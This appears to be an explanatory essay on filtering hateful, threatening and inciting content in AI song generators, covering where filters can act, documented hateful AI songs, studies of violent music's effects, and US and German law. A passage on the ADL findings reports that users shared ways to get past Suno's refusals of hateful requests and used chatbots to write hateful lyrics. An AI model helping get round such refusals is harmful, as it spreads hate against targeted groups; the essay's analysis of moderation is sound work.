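# Filtering hate speech, threats and incitement in AI-generated music without suppressing provocative art

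## How AI song generators work and where a filter can act

A song generator is an AI system that produces recorded music, often with sung lyrics, from supplied lyrics, uploaded audio or a text request describing something like a mood, genre or story. Most of these songs are harmless, but some users have made songs that attack minorities or praise violence, so the companies behind these services need a filter. A filter here means any check, automatic or human, that can stop a song, limit who hears it or take it down. Murder, revenge and insult are long-established and respectable subjects for songs, so a filter that reacts to the subject alone will stop a great deal of ordinary music.

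Jukebox, a research system from 2020, could produce whole songs with singing, but at low fidelity and after hours of computing (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*). Usable text-to-music systems arrived in 2023. The companies Suno and Udio had released full-song products by spring 2024, and in 2025 research groups followed with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

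### From request to recording

*SongGen* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one open model. The user supplies lyrics, a description of the music (instruments, mood, tempo, the singer's gender) and, optionally, three seconds of a voice to imitate. One encoder splits the lyrics into phoneme-like units and represents their pronunciation. Another turns the description into numbers, and a third does the same for the voice clip. The encoders' outputs guide a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which predicts the song as a sequence of audio codes, with fifty time steps per second of sound and eight codes at each step. A decoder then converts the codes into sound, either as one mixed track or as separate vocal and accompaniment tracks.

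Other generators start from random noise and refine it into a song, a method called diffusion (flow matching is closely related). Several 2026 models combine the two approaches. A language model first writes a plan, perhaps a melody or a score, and a second model turns the plan into audio.

The lyrics often exist as text before the system turns them into singing, and a filter can check text much more easily than sound. But the singing does not always match the written lyrics. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that developers now train their models to avoid "lyric hallucination", which suggests that the mismatch is common enough that developers want to fix it.

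On commercial services, words can get into a song without appearing in the original request. Suno's current models accept audio, images and video as well as text, and they can change one word of a finished song while leaving the rest intact, according to the company's chief executive in *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026). ElevenMusic, the song app of the voice company ElevenLabs, lets users upload an existing track and rework it section by section. They can also remix tracks by other artists on the service, according to *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026).

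### Who writes the words

Song generators get their lyrics from different sources, which affects when a filter can first check them. Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) built *Music Arena*, a website where listeners compare the output of two music systems. Some of its models, including SongGen and ACE-Step, cannot sing without being given lyrics. Users typed only a short request, so the site had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write the lyrics first. With such models, the full lyrics exist before any audio does, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

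Riffusion's FUZZ models, by contrast, generated lyrics and audio jointly. A system like this may not provide lyrics to inspect beforehand, so the operator has to check the words afterwards, using either text returned with the song or a transcript of the singing. Google's Lyria 3.5 makes this fairly easy because developers can retrieve the song's lyrics and structure as text alongside the audio, according to the Japanese edition of the company's guide, *Lyria 3.5 で音楽を生成する*.

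Most of the models on Music Arena produced only instrumental music, which removes most of the problem. But an instrumental track can still use the tune of a well-known hate anthem, and a user can give it a hateful title.

### The generators in use in late 2026

Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026 in three versions, a "mini" version open to everyone and two for subscribers only, and Shulman wrote that the company would retire its older models. ElevenMusic moved to a new model two days later (Mulliner, 2026, *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*). Google had added Lyria 3.5 to its Gemini app the week before, letting users choose between a vocal and an instrumental track (McNeal, 2026, *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*). Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, describes songs a couple of minutes long made from text or an image. Udio is still running and streams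 a growing catalogue of its users' songs, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

The most notable new downloadable model is YuE2, from the research group Multimodal Art Projection (M-A-P), which turns lyrics and a style description into an editable score and then into a full song. M-A-P's *YuE2* (2026) reports an average quality score of 6.96 for the best of eight takes over 192 requests, against 6.87 for Suno v5 and 6.56 for Suno v6. Picking the best of eight somewhat inflates the result, but filter designers still should not assume that models outside company control make poor songs.

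| Generator | Where the sung words come from | How people get it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | The user, or the system on a theme the user gives | Company's service | Shulman |
| Udio v1.5 Allegro | The user can supply them | Company's service | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
| ElevenMusic (Music v2.5) | The user or the app | Company's service | White |
| Lyria 3.5 | The system, from text or an image | Google's apps and developer interface | Google |
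| YuE2 | Supplied lyrics | Open weights, non-commercial licence | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
| ACE-Step 1.5, HeartMuLa, DiffRhythm 2 | Supplied lyrics | Open weights | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
| Stable Audio 3 | None (instrumental) | Open weights for the small and medium sizes | Modrzejewski and colleagues |
| MusicGen | None (instrumental) | Open weights | Modrzejewski and colleagues |

The list keeps changing. The developers of LeVo, another song model, released its weights and later withdrew them, but that doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

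### What a filter should catch, and what it should leave alone

Four terms matter here, and people often run them together.

Hate speech is expression that attacks or dehumanises people because of a protected characteristic such as race or religion, though legal definitions vary by country. An example is a cheerful singalong whose verses call the followers of one religion vermin.

A threat is a statement that conveys a serious intention to harm an identifiable person or group. An example is a song in which the singer gives a classmate's full name and street and promises to be at her door on Friday with a knife.

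Incitement means urging others to commit violence, discrimination or another unlawful act. Countries differ on how likely or imminent the act must be. A hymn that asks listeners to burn down a particular refugee hostel on Saturday night is incitement even if the music is gentle.

Explicit content is swearing, sexual content or graphic violence that may offend or be unsuitable for children but is not in itself hate speech, a threat or incitement. For example, a break-up rap about an invented ex, with an obscenity in every line and a lot of sexual detail, is highly explicit but contains no threat or call to action.

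A list of forbidden words would wrongly block the rap and allow the hymn, which contains no swear words. The categories can also overlap. If the hymn named the residents' religion as the reason for the fire, it would be hate speech as well.

Automatic filters mostly rely on classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a text or recording is to belong to a category, such as hate speech. The score often runs from 0 to 1. It measures only likelihood, so a high score does not mean the song is very harmful. The company picks a threshold, the score above which the system blocks the song, restricts it or sends it to a human reviewer. Stopping an acceptable song is called a false block, and letting a harmful one through is called a miss.

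Suppose a classifier for violent content gives a murder ballad, a traditional folk song about a killing, a score of 0.72 and gives the hymn 0.41. With a threshold of 0.6, the company wrongly blocks the ballad and misses the hymn. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets the ballad through, but the hymn still passes. Lowering it to 0.4 blocks both, along with a good many other songs. No threshold gets both right, because the classifier scored the ballad higher than the hymn. The only remedy is better information about what each song is meant to do, and the amount available changes a lot between when a user types a request and when a stranger hears the result.

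### One murder ballad, five places to check it

A user might ask for a slow Appalachian ballad in which a man in a prison cell tells how he drowned his sweetheart. The man is a persona, a character who speaks in a song and whose words need not express the author's views.

When a user submits a request, a filter can check its sentence or two of text, any uploaded files, and whatever the service holds about the account, such as a declared age or earlier violations. Filtering at this stage takes the least computation because the generator has not yet made any audio, but it also relies on the least evidence. A request for a murder ballad, for example, could lead to a song that mourns the dead woman or one that gloats over her. Music Arena checked requests at this stage. Kim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to reject explicit themes, including profanity that would be atypical for the style, so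 swearing could be allowed in heavy metal but not in a nursery rhyme. This rule uses genre as context, and it should treat a killing in a murder ballad as normal. The same instruction also covered "culturally insensitive themes", which is vague enough to include satire.

An instrumental generator may have almost no text to filter except the user's request. Google's older, instrumental version of Lyria blocked requests that broke its guidelines, according to Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide*. A service can also change a request rather than block it. Shulman (2026) explains in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that when a request names a specific artist, Suno removes the name and steers the request towards a description of the music. Suno does this to prevent imitation, but a service could presumably do the same with a request for a ballad about drowning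 a real, named woman.

A filter can act next on the lyrics, which provide most of what it needs to judge the ballad. It can consider who is speaking, whether the victim is a real person, whether any line addresses the listener, and how the story ends (in many such ballads the killer hangs). The text leaves out the tune and the delivery. If users can change even a single word in a finished song, the service has to check the lyrics again after every edit, because replacing an invented name with a real one could turn a story into something close to a threat.

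The third place a filter can act is the finished recording, where the singing itself is first available. The recording may contain words that were never on the lyric sheet, either because the generator departed from the text or because they came in with uploaded audio. Delivery also matters, since a mournful reading and a triumphant one can leave listeners with different ideas of what the song approves of. But sound is harder to work with. Liu and colleagues note that accompaniment tends to be louder and steadier than the voice and masks it in a mixed track. They raise this as a problem for training, but it must also make the words harder to transcribe automatically. A generator that outputs the vocal separately reduces this difficulty.

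The fourth place a filter can act is publication. Until then, the user may be the only person who has heard the ballad. Much of the music on Suno is never made public, according to Shulman, who mentions lullabies and songs for a partner. Publication adds a title, a cover image, a description and an audience, and these can change what the same recording means. The ballad is folk music under a title like "The River Song", but if the user titles it with a former girlfriend's name and puts her photograph on the cover, she might reasonably take it to the police. A check on the lyrics could not catch this, because the title and cover are not part of them.

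A company also starts to lose control of copies once a song is published. ElevenMusic's users can download a track or save it directly to SoundCloud, White writes, and a takedown on the original service does not remove those copies. Suno announced in August 2026 that it would restrict downloads to hinder mass distribution and would adopt audio watermarks and fingerprints, which let other platforms recognise a song as Suno's. This can help trace a hateful song, but a watermark does not show whether the lyrics are hateful. A song from an open-weight model may face its first check when it is published on someone else's platform, because earlier checks exist only if the person running the model has installed them.

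Complaints are the last point at which a filter can act. Suno's *Safety Center* describes a report button on clips, comments and profiles, and penalties that range from educational notices to removal of content and action against the account. Listeners may have information that no automatic check has, such as that the woman in the ballad is real, or that a harmless-looking phrase has become a slur in one town. But some people complain simply because they dislike murder ballads, so a reviewer still has to listen to the song. By then, any harm may already have happened.

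Complaints are also lopsided evidence of a filter's mistakes. Any listener may report a harmful song that the filter missed, but the company will learn of a wrongly blocked song only if the person who requested it objects.

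## Hateful and violent AI songs: what has been documented and what effect they have

The companies that run song generators hold the logs that would show how often people ask for hateful songs, but the public evidence comes from outsiders who searched forums, social media and streaming charts. They have found songs that joke about gas chambers, praise a mass murderer and urge attacks on crowded places, and one song against asylum centres almost topped a national chart. None of this research shows what share of AI songs are hateful, and even thousands of hateful songs could be a tiny fraction of the total. Almost 40 per cent of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI, according to Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026), though "used AI" need not mean that AI made the whole song.

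### What investigators found on the forums

In June 2024, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, published *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate*, which refers to "a vast library of disturbing songs" and describes about a dozen. One praises the man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Others celebrate Hitler, repeat racist stereotypes about Covid-19 or demand that foreigners leave Germany. The list also includes a love song that alludes to burning down a federal building. This is a much weaker example, because without knowing more about the singer and the story, it is hard to distinguish from a song that uses an ordinary violent persona.

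The ADL's investigators took many of their examples from 4chan, Kiwi Farms and Telegram, including a Telegram channel devoted to offensive AI content. They do not say how many songs they listened to. Searching these platforms is a good way to learn what hateful AI songs are like, but it can't show how common they are. The examples do show that Suno's filter missed some hateful songs. Suno was already refusing openly hateful requests, as the ADL acknowledges, but users were sharing ways to get around the refusals.

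Suno did not answer the ADL. Four days after publication, a search of Suno's catalogue no longer found any of the songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *$125m-backed Suno is being used to make racist and antisemitic music*. Music services had problems with hateful recordings well before AI could generate songs from a text prompt. The same article recalls that Spotify removed white supremacist bands in 2017, that the BBC found more racist music on several streaming services in 2020, and that the ADL counted 40 white supremacist artists on Spotify in 2022.

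AI lets more people make these songs, and make more of them. In *Melodies of Malice*, Heron Lopes (2024) of Leiden University describes threads on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where thousands of posts were devoted to making propaganda music. Experienced users coached beginners, and few people wrote their own lyrics because chatbots took less effort and often wrote better ones. Users frequently set the same hateful lyrics to several genres to reach different listeners. The targets included Jewish, Black, Indian and Haitian people. One song urged lonely, suicidal listeners to commit terrorist attacks in places such as cafés and hotel lobbies.

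Lopes published that study with the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) and also wrote a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT). *Understanding How AI Fuels the Creation and Spread of Extremist Music* says that he collected and analysed "relevant interactions" on the board for this research. He doesn't say how many posts he analysed or what made one relevant. The method suits his aim of learning how these communities work, but it doesn't measure prevalence. Some of his evidence of reach consists of 4chan users boasting that their songs were all over the internet, and such claims are unreliable.

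Jonathan Pieslak, a professor at the City University of New York who studies the culture of extremism, found very little audience for such songs. On Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, he found two threads about AI music, one between two users over about two months and the other among three people over less than a month. A pro-Hitler song in Suno's catalogue had 158 plays. Pieslak's *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism* describes the music as offensive parody and racist mockery, and concludes that its reach "appears modest at best".

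Pieslak and Lopes could both be right. Posts on 4chan are anonymous, so thousands of them may come from a few prolific users, and one user quoted by Lopes claimed to have published 40 songs. But Pieslak's numbers are also incomplete, because a play count on Suno leaves out copies on YouTube or Telegram, and two quiet threads on one forum are little evidence of what happens on others. His assessment also predates the biggest hit of this kind, a Dutch song from 2025.

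### A chart hit against asylum centres

In October 2025, three weeks before a general election, a Dutchman calling himself JW "Broken Veteran" released an AI-generated song whose title means "We say no, no, no to an asylum centre". A group of research organisations, the Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory (HEIO), was monitoring the campaign online. The song passed a million streams in 13 days and reached number two on Spotify's Netherlands Top 50, according to HEIO's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026). By the end of October, people had used it in more than 2,500 TikTok videos. Mixmag Asia reported that it also entered the top five of Spotify's global viral chart.

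HEIO's investigators identified the creator and found no extremist affiliations or foreign operator. He had still reached a far larger audience than Pieslak found for the forum songs.

It is less clear whether a filter should have stopped the song. Opposing asylum centres is a political position, and people can sing about it. But the lyrics also portray asylum seekers as a flood drowning the country, and several Dutch media outlets called the song xenophobic or racist. Spotify decided that the song did not break its rules and left it up. The case is strong evidence that a song like this can reach many people, but much weaker evidence that a filter missed something it should have caught.

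Removing the song proved difficult. TikTok made it unavailable in the Netherlands in November, but it kept playing under existing videos, and remixes stayed up under other names. On 12 November the creator's songs disappeared from Spotify and YouTube. He said he had not removed them and suspected a hacker. HEIO traced the disappearance to DistroKid, the company that delivered his music to the streaming services. DistroKid had removed his account. The songs were back within days.

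By then, students and activists had urged people to stream a song by the Dutch singer Sophie Straat until it overtook the AI track, and it reached number one, according to Ad Valvas' *Students beat AI song with Sophie Straat*. Volunteer applications to the Dutch Council for Refugees rose after the news coverage. The council also released an AI song in reply, which a filter that blocked songs about asylum centres would also have blocked.

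The Dutch case also bears on Pieslak's argument that AI music will never mean much to extremist organisations. He thinks a song gets its authority from the people who made it, so a machine-made anthem would embarrass a movement, and a jihadi group in particular would risk looking illegitimate. That may well be true of organisations, but ordinary listeners often can't tell that a song is AI-made. In a survey by the streaming service Deezer and the research company Ipsos, 97 per cent of respondents could not distinguish fully AI-made tracks from human ones, according to DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025). The name "Broken Veteran" also gave the Dutch song a human story, whether or not the singer was human.

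In August 2024 the German AI song "Verknallt in einen Talahon", about a crush on a young man from a migrant background, reached number 48 on the German singles chart and number three on Spotify's global viral chart, according to Pulse-Z. Its creator wrote it as a joke among friends. "Talahon" is a label for young men whom people stereotype as aggressive and sexist, and some far-right groups use it as a slur. A cheerful retro love song like this can pass most hate speech tests and still spread a slur to a very large audience.

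More recent figures cover AI content in general, not just songs. CyberWell, an organisation that tracks antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that it had confirmed as antisemitic. Its *AI-Generated Antisemitism* reports that they had more than 30 million views in total, or roughly 100,000 each on average. Because CyberWell selected the posts for being antisemitic, they can't show what share of AI content is antisemitic. They do suggest that AI-made hate can reach a much larger audience outside the forums than Pieslak's 158 plays would indicate. Platforms eventually removed 63.5 per cent of the posts, but explicitly violent ones often got hundreds of thousands of views first.

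### How harmless trends carry hateful songs

The most careful study of how hateful songs circulate concerns songs that do not appear to be AI-made. *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, by Marloes Geboers and Marcus Bösch (2025), covers far-right sounds on TikTok around the German state elections of September 2024. TikTok users can reuse the sound from someone else's video with one tap, and each sound has a page listing the videos that use it. Geboers and Bösch started with two nationalist hashtags, picked two hateful songs from the results and collected the posts that used them in late August. They checked the links again in early October and early December.

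The first song demeans people of Turkish descent and calls for killing them. The posts played only its instrumental opening, as part of a popular game in which users show off their taste in music by recognising a song from its intro. Most players use harmless songs. When the researchers searched for the game's slogan from a new account, a post with the hateful song was the ninth result.

The second song is openly violent. It sets lyrics about killing immigrants and leftists to the tune of a 1970s German singalong, so someone looking for the original can easily come across the racist version.

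| Posts using the song | Still online in October 2024 | Still online in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First song, intro only, with coded images (65 posts) | 85% | 75% |
| First song, intro only, with hateful text (38 posts) | 66% | 53% |
| Second song, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Second song, posts with hateful text | 65% | 59% |

Posts with hateful text disappeared much more often than posts whose hate was only in the sound. TikTok, or the users who report videos to it, seem to have noticed text more readily than lyrics. This is uncertain, because an outsider can't tell whether TikTok removed a post or its author did. There was also no comparison with ordinary posts, some of which would have disappeared in the same months. The samples are also small and come from one country during one tense campaign.

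Few people watched most of these videos. The average was 1,821 plays for the first song and 1,457 for the second, compared with 73,352 for posts under a far-right hashtag that mixed racist songs with mainstream hits. Geboers and Bösch suspect that TikTok was keeping the hateful songs out of its recommendations. They argue that the songs still matter because they help far-right users find each other. This is plausible, but the study did not measure it.

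Many people who spread a sound may not know what it is. In related research, Geboers and colleagues looked at 36 accounts that had used another far-right song in motorbike videos. Only three were clearly fascist, and the other 33 showed no clear right-wing leaning. Counting the videos that use a hateful song therefore overstates how many people support its message. This also applies to the 2,500 TikTok videos with the Dutch song, some of which may have mocked it.

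The German findings favour filtering lyrics before a song is published. A lyrics check can't detect anything in an instrumental clip, and by the time a song has become a sound on TikTok, people have copied it under many names.

### Do the songs cause harm?

Effects on listeners range from a passing mood to an attack on a stranger, and the evidence gets thinner as the harm gets worse.

*Exposure to Violent Media*, published in 2003 by Craig Anderson, Nicholas Carnagey and Janie Eubanks, is the best-known laboratory work. It reports five experiments with more than 500 college students. In the basic design, some students heard a song with violent lyrics, others heard a similar song without them, and everyone then completed tests of mood and thought. Students who heard the violent song reported feeling more hostile in four experiments and had more aggressive thoughts in four. In one task, they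 were more likely to interpret ambiguous words such as "rock" and "stick" as aggressive.

The experiments measured shifts in average scores within minutes of the song. They did not test whether anyone behaved more aggressively, and the researchers thought the effect might fade quickly. The participants were also college students in a laboratory, who are not much like a lonely teenager who plays the same song every night.

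In *Music and Aggression* (2006), Peter Fischer and Tobias Greitemeyer measured behaviour by playing men either misogynous or neutral songs and then letting them decide how much hot chilli sauce another person would have to eat. The men who had heard the misogynous songs gave more to a woman than to a man. This result is closer to hate speech than Anderson's, because the lyrics attacked a group and the aggression was directed at a member of it. But giving someone chilli sauce in an experiment is much less serious than assault, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted into the following week.

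One small study found no evidence that years of listening to violent music make fans numb to real suffering. Yanan Sun and colleagues (2019) showed 32 fans of violent death metal and 48 non-fans a violent picture to one eye and a neutral picture to the other. Most people's attention goes to the violent picture, and this bias was as strong in the fans as in the non-fans. However, people who choose death metal may differ from other people to begin with.

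There is much less evidence for claims about bonding and recruitment. Lopes writes that hateful songs strengthen the commitment of existing extremists and radicalise new ones, and he quotes users who say they now listen only to songs they have generated. GNET (2024) similarly describes music as a way of fixing extremist ideas in listeners' minds, often without their noticing. Neither Lopes nor GNET followed listeners over time. A man who makes 40 racist songs is presumably committed already, and nobody can tell from his posts whether the songs strengthened his commitment.

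*Does the Music Matter?* by Heather LaMarre, Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and Gregory Hoplamazian (2012) provides the nearest experimental evidence. White American students heard white-power rock, mainstream rock or Top 40 pop while they waited, and then divided money among student groups for different ethnicities. Those who heard white-power rock favoured the white group, but so did those who heard mainstream rock, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to hateful lyrics. Perhaps any music that students associate with white people would have had the same effect.

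The closest study of actual violence concerns drill, a style of rap with dark lyrics that the London police have blamed for gang attacks. In *Violent Music vs Violence and Music* (2020), Bennett Kleinberg and Paul McFarlane used software to score how positive or negative the wording of drill lyrics was over time. They compared the scores with police records of three kinds of violent crime in London and found no meaningful relationship. If anything, the lyrics had become more positive. However, a score for negative wording can't distinguish grief from a threat, and citywide crime figures would not reveal whether a particular song provoked a stabbing. The study is evidence against the idea that drill as a genre drives violence, but it doesn't rule out that individual tracks have led to violence.

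No study has tested whether AI-generated hate songs lead to violence. Lopes cites Guardian reporting that Suno songs shared in Facebook groups may have contributed to the far-right riots in Britain in the summer of 2024. It would be very hard to isolate the effect of a few songs, because so much else was circulating in the same weeks.

Incident databases can make the evidence look firmer than it is. The OECD's *AI-Generated Anti-Asylum Song Sparks Outcry in the Netherlands* (2025), which uses automated labels to classify news stories about AI, lists seven articles about the Dutch song and labels six of them as incidents in which harm occurred. The seventh is labelled differently on the grounds that it reports no resulting harm, although it covers the same streaming campaign as two of the others.

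### What this means for the case for filtering

The measured effects are a poor basis for deciding which songs to block. Anderson and his colleagues found that humorous violent songs also raised hostility, so a company that blocked every song with this brief effect would have to block comic songs and murder ballads along with the hymn that urges listeners to burn down a refugee hostel. It would wrongly block a large number of songs to prevent some bad moods. The drill study doesn't justify blocking a whole genre either.

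A better argument starts with the harm to the people the songs are about. A woman has good reason to be afraid of a song that gives her name and street and threatens to come for her with a knife, even if the singer doesn't mean it and no other listener becomes more aggressive. A song that calls the followers of a religion vermin degrades them even if it persuades nobody. This is a moral claim, which an experiment on students' moods could not prove or refute.

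This argument applies more strongly to a published track than to one that never leaves its maker's account, because the wrong is greater when the targets, or many other people, hear the song. It also requires a real target, so it does not cover violence against an invented sweetheart in a ballad.

The main objection to a song that urges suicidal listeners to attack a café is that one of them might do it. Nobody has measured how likely that is, and the chance for any one listener is presumably minute, but an attack could kill many people. Blocking the song would restrict songwriters very little, since they can portray a killer's despair without telling the audience to copy him. A company can reasonably block it without waiting for better data. The same reasoning doesn't justify blocking every song with a killing in it, because depicting a killing isn't the same as urging listeners to commit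 one, and blocking all those songs would remove a lot of good music.

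## What the law forbids in a song, country by country

A company that runs a song generator can generally refuse any song, because free speech guarantees mostly restrain governments. Its designers still need to know the law, because publishing some songs can lead to prison and because judges have decades of practice at telling a violent persona from a real threat. Their answers differ so much that the same song can be lawful in the United States and a crime in Germany. Criminal liability falls first on the person who makes or publishes the song, and the company's own liability is a separate question.

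### The United States

Most hate speech is lawful in the United States. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech because of its message, with a few exceptions, including incitement, threats, obscenity and defamation. Hate speech is not one of them. Chief Justice Saylor (2018), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Knox*, traces this to the US Supreme Court's principle that the government may not ban an idea because society finds it offensive. The First Amendment also covers music, and it protects crude and tawdry expression as much as refined expression.

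The Supreme Court applied the principle to a rock band in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). The trademark office had refused to register the name of the Slants, an Asian American group, because the name is a slur. The band had chosen it to make the word less hurtful. All eight justices who heard the case found the refusal unconstitutional, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four of them that the Constitution protects even speech that demeans people for their race or religion. Officials could have used a power to silence racists against the Slants as well. Under the same rule, a cheerful singalong calling the followers of one religion vermin is also lawful.

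Incitement is one of the exceptions, and it is narrow. Ohio convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that law in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) because it punished mere advocacy. Under the ruling, a state may punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and the words are likely to cause it. The National Constitution Center calls this one of the world's most speech-protective tests and confirms that it is still good law. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because a call to act at some indefinite time does not meet the requirement of imminence.

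Songs rarely meet this test. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne sued the singer and his record company. A California appeal court ruled against them, finding that the songs contained no command to act immediately and that reasonable people take lyrics as figurative.

The hymn that asks listeners to burn down a particular refugee hostel on Saturday night is a harder case. Playing it to an angry crowd outside the hostel that evening is very probably incitement, but the same recording may well be lawful on Tuesday in an account with three followers. A filter that reads the lyrics before publication can't tell how the song will be used, so a company that tried to copy the American test would have to let the hymn through and wait to see what happened.

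### Threats in American law, and the rapper who named two officers

In the United States, a threat can be illegal even if no crowd hears it and it sets no time for the violence. But courts separate "true threats" from speech that only sounds threatening. During the Vietnam War, a young man named Watts told a discussion group in Washington that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969 because he was speaking in a political debate, he had sworn never to join the army, and his listeners laughed. Many protest songs should be read the same way.

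Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must prove that a speaker accused of making a threat was at least reckless, meaning he knew there was a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway. Billy Counterman had sent a large number of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know, and Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court threw out his stalking conviction by seven votes to two, Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*. The justices accepted that the new requirement would make some real threats harder to prosecute, but thought this was justified to avoid deterring lawful speech, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*.

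The leading case on a song is *Commonwealth v. Knox*. In April 2012 police in Pittsburgh stopped Jamal Knox's car and found heroin, a large amount of cash and a loaded gun. While the charges were pending, he and his co-defendant recorded a rap about killing police officers. In it they named the two officers who were due to testify against them, mentioned when the officers' shifts ended, and promised violence where the officers slept. Gunfire and sirens play behind the words. Somebody else uploaded a video of the song to YouTube, and a link appeared on a public Facebook page that seems to have belonged to the co-defendant. One officer cited the song as one of his reasons for leaving the force and moving away. The other received time off and a security detail.

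Knox answered that he was a poet and entertainer, and the groups supporting him argued that the first-person revenge fantasy is a recurring form in rap and that "Mayhem Mal", the name he rapped under, was a persona. Saylor accepted that rappers, like other artists, adopt characters and that violent lyrics often announce no plan. He upheld the convictions for terroristic threats and witness intimidation because so many details tied this song to real people and a real grievance. The lyrics complain about money the police had actually taken from Knox, and the officers were about to testify in a real trial. Knox also raps that his mother told him not to release the song and that he is doing it anyway to make the city believe him. This line especially weakened the persona defence, because Saylor read it as a sign that Knox knew he had stepped outside fiction.

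The court also considered whether the threat was conditional, whether it went directly to the victims, whether they had reason to think the speaker violent, and how listeners reacted. It did not require proof that Knox planned to carry out the killings, because the fear a threat causes is itself a harm. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2019.

The trial judge had found that Knox meant to intimidate the officers, so Saylor left open whether a less culpable state of mind would be enough. In 2021 an opinion by Justice Dougherty of the same court held that recklessness was enough, and *Counterman* later set that standard for the whole country. Knox's conviction therefore rests on a more culpable state of mind than the law now requires.

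A program that checks the lyrics could detect the two names, the reference to the officers' shifts and perhaps the gunfire, but not the gun in the car or the coming trial. Recklessness is also hard to prove when a machine writes the words. A user who asks for a furious song about a named ex and posts it without listening may never have noticed the line about her street, and a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew of the risk.

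### Germany: attacks on dignity

German law punishes some songs for the harm they do to the people they describe, even when nobody is likely to act on the lyrics. The main offence is *Volksverhetzung*, in section 130 of the Criminal Code. A person commits it by stirring up hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or another part of the population, or by calling for violent or arbitrary measures against them. Insulting or maliciously demeaning such a group is also an offence if it attacks their human dignity. In each case the words must be capable of disturbing the public peace, but no disturbance has to follow. The penalty is three months to five years in prison.

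Most of the difficulty is in deciding where ordinary hostility ends and criminal speech begins. *Rechtsextremistische Musik in ihrer strafrechtlichen Bedeutung* (2012) is a paper on far-right music by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. According to the paper, describing foreigners as subhuman or equating them with animals is an attack on dignity, but denying their right to live in Germany usually isn't. A slogan telling a group to get out may not by itself count as a call for violence, although some commentators disagree. The same slogan beside a swastika does count as one, because readers then take it to mean expulsion as the Nazis practiced it.

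On this approach, the vermin singalong would probably be a crime in Germany. The Dutch song against asylum centres probably would not be, because it opposes a policy, but it depicts asylum seekers as a flood, which brings it closer to being criminal than its title suggests.

The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld an acquittal over a far-right song whose title means "Get out of our way", finding that its text did not amount to *Volksverhetzung*. The prosecutors' appeal partly succeeded on other charges in the same case. In 2015, an appeal court in Hamm held that singing a football chant about a railway to Auschwitz where the public can hear it can amount to the offence, according to Juraexamen.info's *OLG Hamm*. The chant contains no insult or order, and its meaning depends on knowing what happened at Auschwitz, so a classifier that looks for abusive words could easily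 miss it.

Section 130 is also limited to groups within Germany's population, according to a 2026 paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, so a song about people who live only abroad may fall outside it.

Section 111 covers calls to commit a crime. Under the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text of the code, the penalty is up to five years in prison even if nobody responds to the call. Unlike under *Brandenburg*, the crime need not be imminent. It does have to be reasonably specific, according to the 2026 paper, and the hymn is specific enough because it names a building and a night.

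### Germany: a tune that is a crime on its own

Section 86a bans the public use of symbols of Nazi, terrorist and other banned organisations, and a song can be such a symbol. The best-known example is the Horst Wessel Song, the anthem of the Nazi party. In 1987, an appeal court in Oldenburg overruled a more lenient court in Lingen and held that the ban covers either the melody or the text on its own (Trips-Hebert, 2021, *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen*). The maximum penalty is three years in prison.

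To enforce German law, a filter therefore has to recognise tunes as well as text. Trips-Hebert adds that a banned song doesn't have to be well known, so the filter has to cover obscure tunes too. A court applied the ban to a song that few people would recognise today, although the Hitler Youth printed it at the front of its songbooks. Even a few words can be enough to break the law. The courts treated a T-shirt with a slightly altered quotation from the Horst Wessel Song as a banned use, and the Constitutional Court let that result stand.

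Germany's Bundesgerichtshof decided in 2009 that section 86a does not cover Nazi slogans translated into another language. The ruling presumably doesn't protect a user who sets new English lyrics to the Horst Wessel tune, because the melody is itself a banned symbol, whatever language the lyrics are in.

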